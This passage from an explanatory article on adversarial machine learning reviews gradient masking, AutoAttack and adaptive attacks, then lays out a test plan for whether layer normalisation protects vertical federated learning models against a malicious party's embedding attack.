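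Qiu and colleagues left that experiment to future work, and the original tests of the attacks above used image classifiers and a speech recogniser, not VFL models. A fair trial would give the search and the generation attack the same starting point and number of queries. On MNIST at a feature ratio of 30%, the generation attack scored 0%. If the search succeeded there, it would show that a strong enough embedding exists within the cap and that the generation attack failed to find it. If the search also failed, even after many thousands of queries, the more likely explanation would be that no such embedding exists.

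## How should a claim of robustness be tested?

An attack, even a long one, may fail only because it was set up badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No experiment can show that, so researchers can only attack their own defence as hard as possible and find out why each attack failed.

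Many tests of robustness have stopped too early. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect. Gradient masking is a common reason the original tests miss the weakness.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

A defence masks gradients when it deprives the attacker of useful gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place. An attacker who follows the gradient gets lost, while one who searches differently may still succeed. Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of the defence makes this unavoidable. They describe three kinds:

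- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no derivative or one that is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, for example when a defence feeds a network's output back into it many times.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the ICLR conference of 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. When a defence included a step with no derivative, they ran the step as usual to compute the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

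A step in a network's computation can make gradients unreliable without changing the network's predictions. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence that took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically, this returns the original score, but in computer arithmetic it made the gradients unstable. They broke the defence by removing this step.

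Layer normalisation doesn't fit any of the three kinds well. It has an exact derivative and no randomness, and the defence in vertical federated learning (VFL) adds only one such step to the attacker's path. The closest match is numerical instability near an embedding of all zeros, where the layer becomes extremely steep.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

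1. An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must be missing something. The reverse result is less informative. Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks can themselves fail, most often because the model is random.

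The third sign is less reliable in VFL. An image attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, so 100% success must be possible. The finance company can send any embedding, but it can't change the bank's. Its attack may therefore fail even with perfect gradients, so the 0% success rate on MNIST doesn't by itself indicate gradient masking.

### What AutoAttack found in 2020

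Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, a white-box attack called FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth is Square Attack, the random search, with 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

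Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random networks from published defences. On 48 of them, the accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and on 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

Four of their CIFAR-10 results show how misleading a single attack can be. The first network uses a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which Qiu and colleagues cite as the source of their normalisation. The second uses "k-winners-take-all", a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The third is by Pang and colleagues. The fourth, by Madry and colleagues, uses adversarial training, which means it was trained on attacked images. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, with changes to each pixel limited to about 8/255.

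| | Mustafa | Xiao | Pang | Madry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 89.16 | 79.28 | 93.52 | 87.14 |
| Under attack, as originally reported | 32.32 | 52.4 | 31.4 | 47.04 |
| PGD, usual loss | 8.16 | 39.99 | 89.48 | 44.75 |
| PGD, new loss | 1.13 | 32.34 | 0.00 | 44.28 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 79.28 | 0.00 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 33.91 | 20.44 | 35.82 | 53.10 |
| All four together | 0.28 | 18.50 | 0.00 | 44.04 |

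Withstanding one weak black-box attack proves very little about a defence's robustness. Square Attack left Mustafa and colleagues' defence with 33.91% accuracy, slightly above the 32.32% in the original paper, so a researcher who used only that attack would have confirmed the paper's claim. The three white-box attacks each left less than 9%. The attacks also succeeded on different images. Of 10,000 test images, the model still classified 71 correctly under FAB, but only 28 under every one of the four attacks.

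This doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues' defence, because Mustafa and colleagues relied mainly on a special training loss. But Qiu and colleagues tested normalisation only with black-box attacks, so they could have missed the same problem.

Xiao and colleagues' network shows the second warning sign very clearly. The white-box attack FAB didn't fool it on any image, so its accuracy stayed at 79.28%, while the black-box Square Attack cut it to 20.44%.

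Tramèr and colleagues plotted how the lead of the correct class changed as they altered an image by up to 0.1%. The lead stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level, then stayed constant again, because tiny changes in the image affect which activations the network keeps. The exact gradient describes only the small plateau around the image. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck.

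Tramèr and colleagues then estimated an average slope from 20,000 random points around the image, spread widely enough to smooth out the jumps, and repeated this for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.16% on a network for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 50.0%. (Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a black-box attack with finite differences, although the formula they print averages exact gradients.) The attack needed two million evaluations per image, but it showed that the defence gave almost no protection of its own and even undid the benefit of adversarial training.

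Exact gradients can mislead an attacker even when differences between distant points still give the right direction. Qiu and colleagues' explanation requires the opposite, a layer that makes finite differences fail even though its exact gradient is well behaved. That can happen if, for example, the server rounds its outputs, but then a larger probe step should help.

### The wrong loss can make a white-box attack fail

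PGD with the usual loss left Pang and colleagues' network with 89.48% accuracy, barely below its accuracy on ordinary images, but PGD with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 0%. Anyone using a white-box attack to judge normalisation has to avoid mistaking its failure with one loss for robustness.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, y. Croce and Hein write its gradient as

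∇CE = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σᵢ pᵢ·∇zᵢ

where z stands for the raw scores, p for the probabilities, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the model is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. On a network by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Croce and Hein divided its raw scores by a constant, which can't change any label, and PGD became much more effective.

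Their own loss ignores both the scale of the raw scores and any constant added to them:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the raw scores are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. If the network multiplies all its scores by 10, the loss is still −0.5, but the total probability of the wrong classes falls from about 0.018 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class, p_y, then rounds to exactly 1.

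Qiu and colleagues' attacker could also use this loss, because the log-probabilities differ from the raw scores only by a constant shared by all classes. But the formula needs at least three classes, so for a two-class loan decision the attacker would use the plain difference between the two log-probabilities.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack takes account of how a particular defence works. Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers included one in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They broke all thirteen defences they examined, although most of the papers proposing them had tried adaptive attacks. A frequent mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

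Most of their attacks are simpler than the ones they replaced. They attack the whole defence at once where possible, and they check that a better loss means a more successful attack. One of the thirteen defences chose random numbers for every classification and misclassified some unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly until the model made a mistake.

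Fixed collections of attacks can't replace adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Xiao and colleagues' defence kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.16% under an attack designed for it, although the two tests may have used slightly different networks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated part of the process. Their program starts with an empty collection of attacks and repeatedly adds the one that gives the largest gain per extra step. They applied the resulting collections to 45 leading defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and got a stronger result than the best known one for 29 of them. Automation can improve the minimum test, but the program chooses from a list of existing attacks, so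 it can't produce a new one, such as an attack that rescales its embedding after every step.

Researchers still test claims of robustness unevenly. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on gradient confusion but no label-only attack, while Qiu and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to normalisation.

A defence can also work for a different reason from the one its designers give. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) reports this for defences against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs pictures of people from a trained face-recognition model. One of these, BiDO, is supposed to work by weakening the statistical dependence between the training images and the network's activations. It lowered the attack's success rate from 88.2% to 78.0%, but the measured dependence hardly changed.

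Torp and colleagues then adjusted BiDO so that it actually weakened the dependence. The measure of dependence fell from about 74 to below 10 at three of the four points they checked in the network, yet the attack succeeded slightly more often, 81.5% of the time. Next they tested their explanation that protection comes from relying on non-robust features. When they trained a network to prefer such features, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%.

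The normalisation claim calls for the same approach: someone has to change the accuracy of the gradient estimates and the attacker's influence separately.

### Which models to train

Testing should start with MNIST at a feature ratio of 30%, because normalisation made the largest difference there, from 85% to 0%. BANK at 10% would add a two-class task. The server should apply the normalisation, so that the attacker can't skip it. The attacker should know that the server normalises embeddings, since Carlini and colleagues argue that it isn't reasonable to assume a defence can stay secret.

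The test needs four versions of the model:

- one with no added step
- one with layer normalisation of each party's embedding
- one with a plain cap on length, which replaces v with v · min(1, L/‖v‖), where L is the cap and ‖v‖ the length of v
- one with fixed rescaling, which divides each coordinate by a constant

The plain cap tests influence alone, so L should be just large enough for nearly all genuine embeddings to fit. If most of them reach the cap, it is in effect L2 normalisation and no longer a separate test. Fixed rescaling is a control because it can neither hide a gradient nor limit length. If fixed rescaling protects the model as well as layer normalisation does, something else in the training must be responsible.

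All four versions should be about equally accurate on ordinary inputs, say within half a percentage point. Otherwise, an attack might fail just because the model classifies poorly, as happened with dropout. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the models rely equally on the attacker's embedding, so the researcher should also measure this reliance by replacing the embedding with one from another random sample and recording how much accuracy falls.

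Poisoning complicates the comparison because noise that stands out against small embeddings may be faint against large ones. The size of the noise should therefore be a fixed fraction of the embeddings' normal spread in each version. The test should also include a second set of models without poisoning.

### Checking the estimates directly

The researcher takes, say, 1,000 embeddings from different stages of real attacks, estimates the full gradient at each with 32 queries, and computes the cosine similarity between that estimate and the exact gradient from backpropagation. Two unrelated directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.25 or −0.25, so a single cosine of 0.25 is no evidence that the estimate resembles the true gradient, although an average of 0.25 over many embeddings would be.

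The generation attack moves one coordinate at a time, so the share of estimated slopes with the correct sign, which would be 50% by guessing, matters at least as much as the angle. Cases where both queries return the same answer should be counted separately, because the estimated slope is then zero and has no sign.

The researcher should repeat the measurement in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and with the probabilities rounded to four decimal places. If the estimates are good in 64-bit arithmetic but useless after rounding, normalisation has at most made the slopes smaller, and the rounding hides them. The researcher should also make all the same measurements on the model without normalisation. If its estimates are just as poor, poor estimates can't explain why the attack works on one model and not on the other.

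### Giving the original attack a fair chance

Next, the researcher should vary the attack's settings. The probe step could run from 0.0001 to 1 in factors of ten. The starting points should include zeros, the noise pattern r, random embeddings with a spread of 1, and stored embeddings from the replay attack. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts were effective in earlier work. The researcher should tune the attack equally against the undefended model, and measure the final success rates on samples not used for tuning.

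The size of each update needs particular attention, because Qiu and colleagues describe it ambiguously. Their algorithm subtracts the whole estimated slope from the coordinate, but their list of settings includes a "step" of 0.01. If the attack multiplies slopes of about 0.1 by this step, 300 iterations move each coordinate by only about 0.02, which would turn a random starting embedding with a spread of 1 by about one degree. If the attack subtracts the whole slope, the same number of iterations could turn it by around 60 degrees.

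The second reading is more likely, since the attack often succeeded from an all-zeros start against networks without normalisation. But if the first is correct, the attack hardly searched at all, and that alone would explain its failure against normalisation.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate rises. The researcher should keep doubling until the rate stops rising, which would take little time here. On Qiu and colleagues' workstation, the generation attack on MNIST took 31.75 seconds, including the time to compute predictions and success rates. The scale attack, which involves no search, took 30.55 seconds. The 600 queries therefore probably took only a second or two, and even 60,000 would take a few minutes.

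### Looking for the strongest possible embedding

The white-box attack estimates the best that any attacker could do. It should follow the exact gradient of the difference between logarithms, averaged over many samples of the source class, and rescale the embedding to a spread of 1 after each step. Its success rate is meant as an upper limit for attacks that only query the model, though not a guaranteed one, because a white-box attack can also get stuck. If any black-box attack does better, this is the second warning sign, and the researcher needs to repair the white-box attack before drawing conclusions from it.

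Brute force, which Carlini and colleagues also recommend, offers an independent check because it doesn't rely on gradients, which normalisation could hide. On MNIST, the top model has only 32 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, and needs about 2,700 multiplications per prediction. Testing a million random normalised embeddings on 1,000 samples would take about 2.7 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. If the top model only added up evidence, the best of the million would typically reach about 90% of the largest possible contribution.

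In another check, the researcher lets the test attacker choose all 32 numbers in both embeddings, including the honest party's. A pair that works certainly exists, because every correctly classified sample of the target class provides one, and it has already passed through normalisation. If the generation attack fails here even with many queries, the cause must be the search or its gradient estimates, not a cap on the attacker's influence. If it succeeds, at least some slopes survive normalisation, though those for the malicious party's own 16 numbers may still be too small to measure.

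The researcher should also run a gradient-free search and a surrogate attack. The surrogate attack is harder to set up properly. Carlini and colleagues advise using a surrogate as similar as possible to the target, such as the same model without the defence. This makes sense for images, where both networks take the same pixels as input. In two separately trained VFL systems, however, the first of the 16 numbers in an embedding may represent entirely different things. An embedding that fools one system is therefore close to meaningless in the other, so the surrogate has to be trained on embeddings from the normalised system itself.

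A failed surrogate attack would be weak evidence of robustness, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, as Tramèr and colleagues note. Benz and colleagues' perturbations succeeded more often, but the targets were undefended image classifiers and any wrong label counted as success.

### Averages can hide the answer

On BANK, Qiu and colleagues' ten embeddings had an average success rate of 30% with normalisation. Three embeddings could have worked on every company and seven on none, in which case strong embeddings exist within the cap and the search missed them most of the time. Alternatively, all ten could have worked on the same 30% of companies, those with the weakest evidence of bankruptcy, which is the pattern a cap on influence would produce.

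Researchers should report the result of every embedding on every sample. An attacker can test several embeddings and keep the best, so the highest success rate measures the danger better than the average does.

Retraining also matters, because testing ten embeddings on one model doesn't show how much models differ. Five models of each version, with different random starting weights, would be a reasonable minimum. If normalisation had no effect, the probability that all five normalised models would resist the attack better than all five unnormalised ones would be 1 in 252.

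### How to read the results

Some combinations of results would support one of the two explanations, but several would support neither:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Normalisation makes the estimates much worse. Exact gradients or brute force find embeddings that work, and better estimates restore the original attack. | Hidden gradients |
| The estimates are as accurate as without normalisation. Every attack fails, and the plain cap on length lowers success about as much. | Capped influence |
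| The estimates are poor, but exact gradients and brute force fail too. | Not hidden gradients as the main cause. The plain cap can show whether limited influence is enough to explain the failure. |
| The estimates are accurate, and the original attack succeeds with more queries or a different update size. | Neither. The first test was too weak. |
| Every attack on the normalised model fails, but the plain cap makes little difference. | Neither in its simple form. Normalisation may have taught the top model to rely less on the attacker, or weakened the poisoning. |
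| Fixed rescaling protects the model equally well. | Neither. The cause lies in how the models were trained. |

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as success. On MNIST, for example, an attack whose success rate rises from 0% back to 70% has recovered most of the original 85%, while one that reaches 10% has not.

Even the clearest result in favour of a cap would apply only to this attacker, who prepares one embedding for a whole class. Researchers would need separate tests for attackers who tune an embedding for each customer or who collect exact gradients during training. Others could add these tests quickly if they had the code and the trained models. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the nine defences from 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.
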